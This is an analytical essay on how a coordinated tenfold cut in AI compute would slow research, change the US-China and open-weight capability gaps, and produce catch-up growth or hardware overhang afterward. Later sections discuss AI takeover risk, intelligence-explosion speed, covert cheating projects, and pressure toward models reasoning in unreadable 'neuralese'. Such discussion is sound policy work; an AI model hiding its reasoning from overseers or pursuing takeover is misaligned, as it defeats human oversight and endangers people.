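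If prices kept falling thirteenfold a year, a company could make up for a tenfold cut in chips in about eleven months, or about seventeen if they fell fivefold a year. Both rates would slow under the cut, because the past declines also depended on better hardware and a steady supply of new models. The rates also measure the price of a fixed level of ability. A company could soon run last year's frontier model much more cheaply, but that would help less with research that needs its best model.

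Small models can recover some quality by using more tokens. Goemans and colleagues cite a 4-billion-parameter model that matched the larger o3-mini by repeatedly combining its own draft answers. This saves chips only if generating the extra tokens takes less compute than running the larger model.

### A tenth of the AI workforce

Companies already rely heavily on agents. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that Codex, its coding agent, produces 99.8 percent of the output tokens generated inside the company. The cut would therefore interrupt a lot of everyday work as well as limit training.

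In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* compared the number of tokens AI systems processed with an estimate of how many a person processes in a day of reading, thinking and writing. It estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers on the tasks AI could then do. A tenth of the compute would still support about 700,000, but that compute would also have to serve the company's customers.

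The shortage would matter more once agents did most of the research. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* guesses that a company that has fully automated AI research could run 20,000 agents in parallel, each working 50 times as fast as a person, which equals a million researchers. If the cut fell evenly across the company's uses of compute, it could run about 2,000. Redwood Research also speculates that a tenfold gain in software could triple the number of agents and make each one more skilled and 1.25 times faster. On that assumption, restoring the original amount of work would take a 55-fold gain in software. The agents would be much more skilled by then, so the company could return to its original output of useful research well before reaching that 55-fold gain.

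AI companies might keep their AI agents running and cut other uses of compute. In the scenario behind AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a leading company at the end of 2027 needs 6 percent of its compute to run a million superintelligent agents at 50 times human speed. After a tenfold cut, the same agents would take 60 percent of the remaining compute. The company could keep them all running, but they would have few chips for experiments.

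### Taking compute from customers

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about equally between research and customers. A company with 100 units of compute and the same split would use 50 for research. After a 90 percent cut, it would have 10 units in total. If it put all 10 into research, its research compute would fall fivefold, from 50 to 10, while its total compute fell tenfold.

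The table gives the long-run slowdown from the earlier formula, with b between 1 and 1.7. It also gives the delay from the simplified two-year calculation, assuming software grew tenfold a year before the cut.

| Share of remaining compute for customers | Cut in research compute | Long-run slowdown | Delay after a two-year cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 10-fold | 5 to 6 | 19.5 months |
| A quarter | 6.7-fold | 3.8 to 4.4 | 17.5 months |
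| None | 5-fold | 3.1 to 3.5 | 15.5 months |

If the company stopped serving customers, it would make as much progress in two years as it ordinarily makes in about eight months, nearly twice as much as under an even cut. Moving chips from customers to research is therefore one of the most effective ways to reduce the cut's effect. It is also technically easy for reinforcement learning, because many of the chips used for it run the model on practice problems, much as they would run it for customers.

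The main obstacle to moving chips from customers to research is money, because customers pay for much of it. Epoch AI found that demand for tokens already appeared to be growing much faster than supply. If nine tenths of the supply disappeared, customers would bid up the price of the rest, and each chip moved to research would cost the company more in lost sales. Long-term contracts would also tie up some capacity, and governments might insist that hospitals or public services keep their access.

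How much compute each lab kept would also depend on who owns the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud providers, which might use the chips that still ran for something else. Google and Meta own huge fleets and assign only part of them to their frontier AI teams, so they could protect those teams by taking chips from other parts of the business.

A company with enough cash might instead buy compute from other users. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. If the cut left a tenth of the world's AI chips running and these three bought the use of all of them, their total compute would fall only two- or threefold. If they had used half their compute for research before the cut and used all of it for research afterward, their research compute would fall by at most a third. They could hardly afford this for long without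 customers, but a cut in total compute would still need rules about who gets the remainder. A cap on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research, like the one Larsen and Dean propose, would block both ways around the cut, provided inspectors could tell research from other work.

### How far existing models could still spread

People might still find new uses for AI during a pause in development. In a September forum post, *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Charlie_Guthmann (2026) asks how much economic growth the world would lose over one year, or five, if frontier training stopped and everyone could download models as good as Fable or Astra. In this scenario, teams could still fine-tune the models each year with perhaps a hundredth of the original training compute, improve scaffolds, run data centres more efficiently, and reorganise companies around AI. Charlie_Guthmann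 does not estimate the lost growth.

Existing models appear to have a lot of unused value. OpenAI reports that the number of people outside software development who use Codex through an organisation rose 189-fold after August 2025, though from a low base and while the models were also improving. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* describes a "conversion gap", in which some people, firms and countries are much better than others at turning AI's abilities into useful work. Closing it takes training, new procedures and trust, and much of that work could continue while the models stayed the same.

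But the forum question describes a ban on training, whereas the cut would also remove nine tenths of the chips that run models, so AI use would have to shrink at first. If the price of a given ability kept falling fivefold a year, use would take almost a year and a half to return to its level before the cut. Over one or two years, the cut would therefore probably cost the economy much more than a ban on training would, even if both delayed the frontier equally.

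## Developers with less compute: how far behind they are and how a cut would change the lead

Chinese AI companies, and many makers of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), have a fraction of the leading American companies' compute. They are the closest thing to a natural experiment on a tenfold shortage of chips. On most measures they are three to nine months behind. A worldwide cut could slow progress by more than this gap suggests, because these companies learn a great deal from the developers ahead of them, and the cut would slow those developers too.

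### The compute gap

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on compute for research and customers, so the two Chinese companies together spent less than $700 million. Training compute for individual models can differ by as much. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and its speculative guess for OpenAI's o1 is ten times that.

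The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. Dan Wang gives the same ratio in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. OpenAI alone has 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute, about as much as all of China.

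American export controls help maintain the gap by limiting China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Somala and Bye expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce roughly 25 times less total compute than Nvidia (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026). Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China, yet Cottier and Bye calculated from satellite images and public documents that it has only about 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, 2026). Chinese companies also get compute from smuggled Nvidia chips and from Nvidia chips rented in data centres just outside China (Parekh, *AI*, 2026), so a count of chips inside the country probably understates what its companies can use.

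The effects of export controls on China are only a rough guide to the effects of the cut. The controls have slowed the growth of Chinese compute, but Chinese companies kept the chips they were already using. If the leader's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, as world capacity does, a country with a seventh as much has about what the leader had two years earlier. It can stay two years behind as long as its compute grows at the same rate. Under the cut, compute would drop and then stay flat, which has not happened in China.

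### The capability gap

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figure, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that keeps scores comparable over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when its weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. The lag keeps growing until a better open model appears, so by December 3 it was 93 days, or about three months. On that day, Kimi had a score of 337 and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

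Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Amazon runs one of the world's largest fleets of data centres, so a shortage of chips probably doesn't explain the lag. Companies release open models for various commercial reasons, so the open-weight gap is only a rough guide to how far a lack of compute sets developers back.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry and a colleague at Epoch AI, bases that estimate on a version of Epoch's capabilities index that covers only cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The leading closed models had reached 171 by October (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

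Government tests of slightly older models gave similar results. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind on cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, matched GLM-5.2 to a closed model from December 2025 overall and to one from February 2026 in cybersecurity. CAISI's tests therefore put the model less far behind in cybersecurity than overall. Epoch AI found the opposite, so a difference of two or three months between such estimates doesn't mean much.

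Epoch AI puts the average lag in general capability since January 2026 at four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months from October 2025, and a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Results can differ even between two indexes from the same firm. Kimi scored 55 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index quoted in Willison (2026), *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, but Raschka's measure, also from Artificial Analysis, rates the two models equal.

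These numbers all come from comparing public models. Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Followers have unreleased models too, but Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro only twelve days before publishing the weights. If leaders hold their models back for more than twelve days, the true lag is longer than the measured one.

### Why followers stay so close

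Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines how a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up. One way is to invent better algorithms, but most of the evidence suggests the leaders have the advantage there. Experiments take compute, the leaders pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, and the transformer-based language model and the reasoning model both came from companies rich in compute. However, a shortage of chips does push people towards efficient methods, and a small company can more easily risk an unusual design because it loses less when a run fails.

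Copying other people's methods is more promising. Within seven months of the release of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came fairly close to matching it while knowing only the outline of its design. The team's program scored 80 percent on the main measure, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. After OpenAI showed with o1 that a model could learn to reason at length, several companies built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. Knowing that something works saves a follower from running the experiments that would have failed. But the leaders can read the followers' papers too. MiniMax and Z.ai also still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if copying could replace research.

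Developers with less compute probably get their largest advantage from distillation. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 32 billion parameters that scored 94 percent on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97, and 62 percent on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 72. A distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 34 percent on the science questions. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces a tenfold compute disadvantage by a factor of several but does not remove it. Distillation works best for particular skills, and a company that wants reliable reasoning across many kinds of task still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

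Sources disagree about how much of Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, reports Moonshot's reply that K3's jump in performance came mainly from original work on architecture, including a new optimiser and a new form of attention. 佘 adds that the later K3.1 Pro improved on K3 after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation.

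Both sides can be partly right, since a company can train an original architecture on another model's answers. K3.1 Pro is evidence against the claim that Chinese progress is all distillation, but it appeared only about three months after K3, and Moonshot may have had older data to draw on. GLM-5.3 may be a stronger example. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities about five months later. Z.ai could not simply have bought Mythos Preview's answers, though it could have learned from other closed models that were nearly as good.

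Developers behind the frontier can also train towards public tests, which makes their models look closer to the frontier than they are in ordinary use. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. The private figure is probably the better one for estimating how far a shortage of compute sets developers back.

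Chinese developers have a seventh of the leaders' compute, about what the leaders had two years ago, but their models are less than a year behind. Their models are less far behind than their compute because they copy the leaders' work, aim for results the leaders have already shown to be possible, and engineer well. A worldwide cut would leave only the engineering unaffected, because the other two depend on another developer going first.

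A better experiment may have begun in November 2026, when, Parekh reports, Washington and the American companies moved to block smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation all at once. Parekh pictures the American lead growing to nine months, from between three and six. If it does grow, the increase will show how much of the followers' pace depended on these three sources together, but not which mattered most.

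### What the AI Futures Project expects

The comparisons above measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. The lead is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. The two are equal while both developers advance at the same pace, but a compute cut, or a pause by one side, makes them differ.

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival and estimates that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. Dan Wang similarly estimates that American companies lead Chinese ones by six to nine months. In May, Dario Amodei put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Ten weeks later, Moonshot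 released a model that rivalled the American leaders on key benchmarks, but most of those benchmarks did not test the capabilities Amodei was describing.

It may seem odd that a rival six months behind would take twelve to reach a leader standing still. The likeliest explanation is that a follower slows down as it runs out of things to copy. We can use the Project's figures to estimate how much copying contributes. Let G be the gap, measured in years of the leader's normal progress, and suppose that the follower advances at

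p + c × G,

where p is the pace of its own research and c × G is what it gains by copying, which is larger when there is more to copy. The leader's normal pace is 1. With a steady gap of half a year, the follower must be keeping up, so p + 0.5c = 1. If it would also take a year to catch a halted leader, p comes to about 0.2 and c to about 1.6.

The follower's own research would carry it forward at only a fifth of the leader's pace, and copying supplies the other four fifths. This estimate is sensitive to the gap: p is about 0.06 if the gap is four months and 0.42 if it is eight. Still, a fifth of the leader's pace is close to the five- or sixfold slowdown that the growth models imply for a tenfold cut, so the follower's short lag is compatible with a large slowdown under the cut.

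### What a uniform cut does to the lead

Suppose first that two developers do research at the same pace without copying each other, that one is six months ahead, and that a cut slows both sixfold. The follower would then need three years to reach the point where the leader stood when the cut began.

A two-year cut would end before those three years were up. By the end of the cut, the follower would have made four months of ordinary progress. With its compute restored, it would cover the remaining two months at normal speed and arrive after 26 months. The leader would also have moved four months ahead during the cut, so in this case the cut would lengthen the lead in time but leave the gap in capability as it was at the start.

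Now suppose that copying requires no compute and always takes six months. The follower stays six calendar months behind. But under the cut, the leader makes only one month of ordinary progress in that time, so the capability gap shrinks from six months of ordinary progress to one.

The equation above covers the cases in between. In the table, the leader's pace and the follower's own research both slow sixfold, and the gap depends on how the cut affects copying. The gap starts at six months and is measured in months of the leader's normal progress.

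| Effect of the cut on copying | Gap after one year | Gap after two years |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 2 months | 1 month |
| 2.5-fold slowdown | 4.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 6-fold slowdown | 6 months | 6 months |
| 10-fold slowdown | 6.5 months | 7 months |
| Copying stops | 7.5 months | 9 months |

These are illustrations of the equation, not forecasts. Even with free copying, the follower never fully catches up, because there is little left to copy when the gap is small. If both sides got their compute back when the gap was one month, it would widen again, to about five months after a year.

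Which row is closest to the truth depends on what the follower wants to copy. Distilling a particular skill takes very little compute. DeepSeek distilled R1 using about 800,000 examples of some 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. One pass over that data with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10^20 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is about 0.02 percent of R1's training compute, and a company could easily do it with a tenth of its chips. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Training a similar model on that many tokens would take about 0.5 percent of R1's training compute.

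Epoch AI points out that a follower who instantly understood a rival's latest methods would still need perhaps three months to train a new base model with them. With a tenth of the compute, the same training run would take two and a half years, which is longer than the cut would last. The follower could train a smaller model instead, but it would lose some of what it was trying to copy. Large-scale reinforcement learning would slow down similarly.

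Copying of general capability would plausibly slow by a factor of 2.5 to 10, which would leave followers about three and a half to seven months behind after two years. For narrow skills, including some dangerous ones, followers would probably close most of the gap. In cybersecurity, a lead of a few months matters because it gives defenders time to repair software before attackers get equally good tools. Under the cut, existing tools would keep spreading while better ones arrived slowly. In a test by Epoch AI, the open model GLM-5.3 has already worked out attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, in a closed environment, for about $1,000 each.

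The leaders could make copying harder by keeping their best models to themselves or selling them only to chosen customers. With 90 percent less compute, they would have fewer chips for serving customers anyway. Restricting access would reduce their revenue when they already had less capacity to sell. It would also leave outsiders knowing less about what the best models can do, which would be a problem if fear of those models had prompted the cut.

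Epoch AI expects AI research assistants to widen the gap over the next few years, because the companies with the most compute can run more of the best ones. During a cut, relying on AI assistants would be a further disadvantage for the leader. If agents did nearly all of the leader's research, its research effort would fall about sixfold instead of 2.5-fold, and the growth formula gives a long-run slowdown of about eightfold. A follower that still relied on people would slow five- or sixfold. Over two years, the difference between a sixfold and an eightfold slowdown is one month of ordinary progress, so this would narrow the gap slightly without reversing it.

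The leading American companies are so close that the cut could easily change their order. On Epoch AI's general index in October, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each had 169. That three-point gap is much smaller than the average gap of eight points between open and closed models. The company that diverted the most compute from serving customers during the cut might take the lead.

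### Equal percentages, unequal effects

A cut that takes 90 percent of every developer's compute preserves the ratios between them, but it can leave smaller developers unable to run experiments that need a fixed minimum of compute. For example, an experiment might need a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, about the size that Barnett's trend implies for the median new algorithm in 2028. A company with a million H100s would have 100,000 left after the cut, enough to run a hundred such experiments at once, while a company with 5,000 would have 500 left, too few for even one.

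A 2023 paper by Pilz, Heim and Brown on compute efficiency and the spread of AI capabilities describes two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms, which reduce the cost of reaching a given level of performance. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given capability, and the performance effect is that each developer can do better with the same budget. The biggest investors therefore tend to discover new capabilities first and keep their advantage, even as older capabilities spread to everyone else.

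A cut would immediately reverse the access effect, because developers who previously had just enough compute to train a new capability would no longer have enough. Better algorithms would slowly lower the compute needed, but developers would need a tenfold gain in software efficiency to return to where they started, and few would manage that in two years with research slowed down. Fixed minimum compute requirements would therefore favour large developers, while small ones would benefit more from copying. Copying probably matters more for a well-funded company such as Moonshot, but a university group or start-up might drop out of frontier training altogether.

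These effects assume that everyone obeys the cut. An exempt developer that kept all its chips while others lost 90 percent would gain tenfold relative to them. Before the cut, a military programme with 1 percent of the world's AI compute would have a tenth to a fifteenth as much as OpenAI. If it were exempt, it would have about as much as OpenAI during the cut. With a 99 percent cut, an exempt programme that started with 0.1 percent of the world's AI compute would roughly match OpenAI.

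Buterin's proposed lock would probably leave such gaps unless every chipmaker took part, because chips made without the lock would keep running. If Huawei produced 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia, and a 90 percent cut applied only to Nvidia's chips, Huawei's chips would provide 40 percent as much usable compute as Nvidia's. If all of China stayed outside the scheme while the United States complied, the seven-to-one American advantage would become a Chinese advantage of about 1.4 to one.

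An exempt or secret project would have fewer new methods to copy, because the developers it copies from would be moving slowly. It could use existing methods for a while, but would then have to do original research with less compute than the leaders used to have. According to the fitted equation, a follower that started six months behind and kept its old compute would advance at full speed at first, and would overtake a leader slowed sixfold after about two years. A secret project with a hundredth of the leader's original compute would take much longer to overtake the leader, if it ever did.

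Leaks would help a covert project. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* observes that software progress is much more likely than hardware progress to reach covert projects, because someone can steal an algorithm without moving any machines. During the cut, most of the remaining progress would come from software. Forethought suggests improving information security, favoring algorithms that work only at large scale, which a small hidden project could not use, and designing software and chips together so that stolen software would run badly on other hardware. Favoring large-scale algorithms fits poorly with a 90 percent cut, because legitimate developers would have lost most of their compute too.

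### Whether a coordinated slowdown strengthens China

The most common objection to any slowdown is that it would hand the lead to China, and this is a good objection to a cut by one country alone. If the United States cut its compute tenfold for two years and nobody else did, American progress would fall about twenty months behind schedule. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would catch up with a leader who halts in about a year. Gan treats that year as a deadline for every stage of development, because the rival could overtake at any of them. The delay from a two-year cut in one country would be well over a year, while the delay from a one-year cut would be about ten months, just within the deadline.

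Forethought worries that even a slowdown both countries join could help China catch up. It discusses the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China to pause software progress while both keep building compute. Under that plan, China's compute would rise from a tenth of America's to more than half by 2040, and companies would have to publish their algorithms. If the deal then broke down, China would start the race in a much stronger position than it has today. Forethought takes this risk seriously because it thinks Chinese dominance would probably end in a single global dictatorship.

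Forethought nevertheless considers the objection far from decisive, because Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover much more than it would increase the chance of Chinese dominance. Someone who thinks a takeover is unlikely even without a deal, or that a dictatorship would be nearly as bad as a takeover, could agree that the plan trades one risk for the other and still reject it.

Most of this worry does not apply to a uniform cut. China gains on the United States under Plan A because the agreed build-up of chips favours it and because American methods become public. A proportional cut lasting one or two years would leave the United States with seven times China's compute and would not require anyone to publish anything. China could still gain by copying or cheating. In the table above, copying narrows a six-month gap to about three and a half months in a fairly favourable case. Cheating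 is a far greater danger, because if China hid even a third of its chips, it would have four times the compute it was supposed to have.

A uniform cut may look worse to Chinese leaders than to American ones. It would hold China at a seventh of American compute for as long as it lasted, and if copying also became harder, a follower that had been six months behind could fall two years behind. Chinese leaders might still agree to a cut if they feared the technology more than they feared staying second, or if they expected to use the time to build chip factories. They would have less reason to agree if American companies closed off their models during the cut.

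## When compute comes back: catch-up growth and overhang

In the worked example, a two-year cut leaves developers about nineteen and a half months behind where they would have been. Once their chips come back on, they start to recover some of that time. The lasting delay is the part they never recover.

### Two pictures of a restart

In *Cruxes for overhang*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, describes two simple pictures of what happens when developers resume large training runs after a restriction. In the first, progress resumes at its old rate, and developers never make up the lost time. In the second, the level of AI that developers could achieve keeps rising during the restriction, and they jump to that level as soon as they can. AI Impacts expects the truth to be somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

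How soon developers could return to the earlier trend after getting their chips back depends on how much of AI progress came from compute rather than research. One test is how close to GPT-4 a model trained in 2018 with the same compute would have come. A large gap would mean that much of the progress came from research done in the intervening years, which developers could not recover just by getting their chips back. Growth in software efficiency gives a rough answer. If efficiency triples each year, a training run today has a ninth of the effective compute of an equally large run two years from now.

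The speed of catch-up also depends on whether a developer can suddenly train at a much larger scale without wasting most of the compute. A run of 10^28 operations should go better if the same team did one of 10^27 a year earlier. The hardware for such a jump looks feasible, at least with enough money. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated that an American national project could bring the growth of training compute forward by two years. When the cut ended, most of the chips would already exist.

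Several feedback loops make a full return to the curve less likely. Better AI brings in revenue, investors, talented staff, useful data and tools that speed up research, and developers would miss two years of these. On the other hand, OpenAI's sudden progress in pretraining in 2026, after years of stagnation, looks rather like catch-up growth. But OpenAI had plenty of chips for experiments during the slow years, and developers under the cut would not.

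### The worked example after restoration

The example assumes that software improves tenfold a year before the cut, that compute is constant apart from the cut, and that the cut slows research 2.5-fold. During the two-year cut, software improves 6.3-fold, but the best model's effective compute grows only 2.3-fold. When the chips return, each month of training adds 6.3 times as much effective compute as it did before the cut, to a model that has only 2.3 times as much as the best model had then. Capability therefore grows about 2.7 times as fast as normal (6.3/2.3).

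This burst is short. The first three months after compute returns bring roughly six months' worth of ordinary progress. After six months, the delay has fallen from 19.5 months to 15.5, and it eventually settles at a little over 14 months, or 1.2 years.

The lasting delay comes entirely from research that nobody did. In two years at 1/2.5 of its normal speed, research advances by 0.8 years, so 1.2 years' worth is missing. The missing training hardly matters in the end, because new training with better algorithms soon dwarfs it. For a cut lasting D years that slows research by a factor of v, the lasting delay is

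D × (1 − 1/v).

A one-year cut therefore leaves a lasting delay of 0.6 years, or about seven months, down from ten months on the day it ends.

| Slowdown in research (v) | Delay when a two-year cut ends | Lasting delay | Growth just after restoration, relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 months | None | 9 times |
| 1.8-fold | 18 months | 10.5 months | 4 times |
| 2.5-fold | 19.5 months | 14.5 months | 2.7 times |
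| 5-fold | 21 months | 19 months | 1.4 times |
| 10-fold | 21.5 months | 21.5 months | Normal |

How much research depends on compute is disputed. The answer has little effect on the delay at the end of the cut, but the lasting delay is twice as long if research slows by a factor of 10 rather than 1.8. A larger research slowdown also leaves less catch-up growth, because developers end the cut with fewer untried algorithms.

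Companies that expected their chips back would have a reason to use their remaining compute for experiments and put off large training runs. If a company had split its compute equally between research and customers before the cut, then moved all that remained to research, the elasticity used here implies that its research would slow only about 1.9-fold. The lasting delay would be about eleven months.

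Suppose that research effort would have grown 1.8-fold a year, that the cut lowers it 2.5-fold throughout, and that it then returns to its old path. Software is about eleven months behind when the cut ends, five months behind a year later, and three months behind a year after that. These figures illustrate the equations and aren't a forecast. They also leave out the fact that ideas get harder to find, which would shrink the lags further because a developer that has fallen behind has easier improvements left to find.

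That recovery depends on research effort growing over time regardless of AI progress, as companies add people and chips. If effort grew only because AI was improving, the cut would delay that growth too, and most of the lost time would not be recovered. By late 2026, AI was doing enough of the research that effort was growing partly for each reason.

### Chips that pile up during the cut

So far the example has kept compute constant apart from the cut. Now suppose that compute would have tripled each year without the cut, and that factories keep making chips during the cut while their owners store them. After two years, developers have nine times the compute they started with, and the lasting delay falls to about 0.8 years. The missing research is the same as before, but progress now normally comes from more chips as well as better software, so developers need less time to make up the difference.

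If chip production stops for the two years instead, developers return to the compute they had when the cut began. They have lost two years of hardware growth as well as the missing research, and the lasting delay is about 1.5 years. That estimate may be too low, because having fewer chips than planned would also mean fewer experiments in later years. How far production would fall depends on chipmakers and their investors.

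The two cases differ much more in the speed of the restart. With chips in storage, capability at first grows about 19 times as fast as normal, and the first month brings seven months of ordinary progress. With production stopped, capability grows at about twice the normal rate. No company could reach the higher rate in practice, because stored chips need buildings, electricity and networks, and training a new base model takes months. The public would probably see very little improvement for a while, then an unusually large one in a single release.

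A stock of unused chips that allows such a jump is called a hardware overhang, and the risk of creating one has been a standard objection to pausing AI since at least 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes the argument that a six-month pause would slow algorithmic progress very slightly and hardware progress not at all, so AI would advance in one giant jump when the pause ended and companies rushed to use the better computers. That argument was about a pause in training with all the chips still running. The compute cut would slow research far more, which would make the jump smaller, but the objection still applies if factories keep making chips that go into storage.

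A jump is worse than the same progress spread over two years if people need time at each level of capability to study the models and adapt to them. That time is probably most valuable just before AI becomes very dangerous. In the constant-compute example, a capability that was five months away when a two-year cut began would still be about two and a half weeks of ordinary progress away when the cut ended. It would then arrive in about a week.

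### Overhang in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* examines several hundred graphs of technological progress and finds no good example of this pattern. A good example would show a clear trend, then a pause with an outside cause, then rapid growth back to the old trend because some important input had improved during the pause.

The closest example was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when war diverted industry, and did not properly resume until 1963. In the meantime, engineers had developed the jet engine. Once a jet-powered car broke the record, speeds rose extremely fast for two years, but stalled again before quite reaching the old trend.

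Jet engines existed for years before private buyers could easily get them, because the armed forces had first claim. So the one partial success in the search resembles Buterin's proposal for chips, in that people withheld an input and then released it. But hardly anyone spent much money on land speed records, whereas AI companies would have enormous incentives to use their chips as soon as they could.

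Fibre-optic cables fit the expected pattern better, because progress paused and then returned fully to the trend. But the pause had a technical cause, since the next generation of cable needed three simultaneous design changes where earlier ones had needed only one. Nuclear power gives less reason to expect catch-up growth. Building costs were falling in the 1960s, then rose as regulation tightened. Advocates hope that lighter rules would cut costs about tenfold, back to their 1960s level, but nobody expects reactors to become as cheap as sixty years of uninterrupted progress would have made them.

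AI Impacts suggests, more speculatively, that overhang is rare because temporary bans tend to become permanent, money and talent move elsewhere, and makers of the input improve it more slowly once they lose a major customer. It concludes that AI progress would be more likely to resume at a similar or slower pace than to jump ahead. I would give this less weight for a cut with a fixed end date, because most of the historical pauses were very different from that. Companies that knew when their chips would return could keep their best researchers and plan for the chips' return.

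### The dry-tinder argument

More recently, Forethought argued that a slowdown can create danger later. Its essay discusses Plan A, a proposed deal to pause software progress while compute keeps growing. Forethought warns that if the deal broke down, the chips accumulated during the pause could let AI improve itself far faster than if nobody had ever paused.

Under Plan A, compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold rise in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, roughly the reverse of the slowdown it estimates from a tenfold cut. If the plan broke down in 2033, an explosion would therefore be 25 times faster than with 2030 compute, and if it broke down in 2040, about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks in the first case and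 less than a day in the second.

Better algorithms also accumulate. Companies in Plan A can keep looking for them, but an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the deal could start using all the forbidden ones almost immediately. As chips spread, more companies and countries would be able to try to break the deal, and each would have a reason to move first if it suspected that another was about to.

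The 600-fold figure is hard to believe as a literal speed, though even a 25-fold speedup would be bad. A commenter on Forethought's essay objects that some steps take time no matter how many chips are available. An experiment that takes a week to show a result can't inform work on the first day, so making a year of progress in a day would require finding a way around nearly every such wait immediately. The estimate also assumes that one relationship holds across a ten-thousandfold change in compute.

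How much this matters depends on what would happen without a deal. Forethought points out that a faster intelligence explosion could hardly make things worse if AI was already 99 percent likely to kill everyone. But if the risk was 10 percent, and a compute shortage would have prevented an explosion altogether, the extra chips could make things much worse.

For a temporary cut, the same rule of thumb gives much smaller numbers. It depends on how much compute developers have when they reach a given capability, compared with what they would have had at that point without the cut. If factories store chips for two years, developers reach that capability 0.8 years late with 2.4 times as much compute, and an explosion from there would be almost twice as fast. If production stops instead, they have about 56 percent as much compute at that point, and the explosion would be about two-thirds as fast.

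The part of the argument about cheating applies more directly. A country that found a way to restart its idle chips during the cut could run an intelligence explosion about five times as fast as an equal rival that complied. But the explosion would be no faster than if the cut had never happened, because the country already had the chips. Developers also wouldn't build up a store of forbidden algorithms, since the cut would let them use whatever they discovered. They would mainly be waiting to try algorithms that work only at large scale.

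Forethought's preferred alternative is to ban new chip factories and data centres and let AI improve slowly through software. The main drawback is that progress through hardware is probably safer, because plentiful compute lets developers run very large models that reason in readable text. A shortage gives them more reason to use smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal signals that people can't read. The cut would create the same pressure, and developers would keep using the resulting methods after the chips came back.

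Forethought isn't sure which route is safer, but leans towards starting with software because that choice is easier to reverse. People could always build more hardware later, but they would be very reluctant to destroy valuable data centres once they had them. This is a good argument for limiting chip production during a cut rather than relying on storage, since owners of warehouses full of finished chips would press hard for permission to use them.

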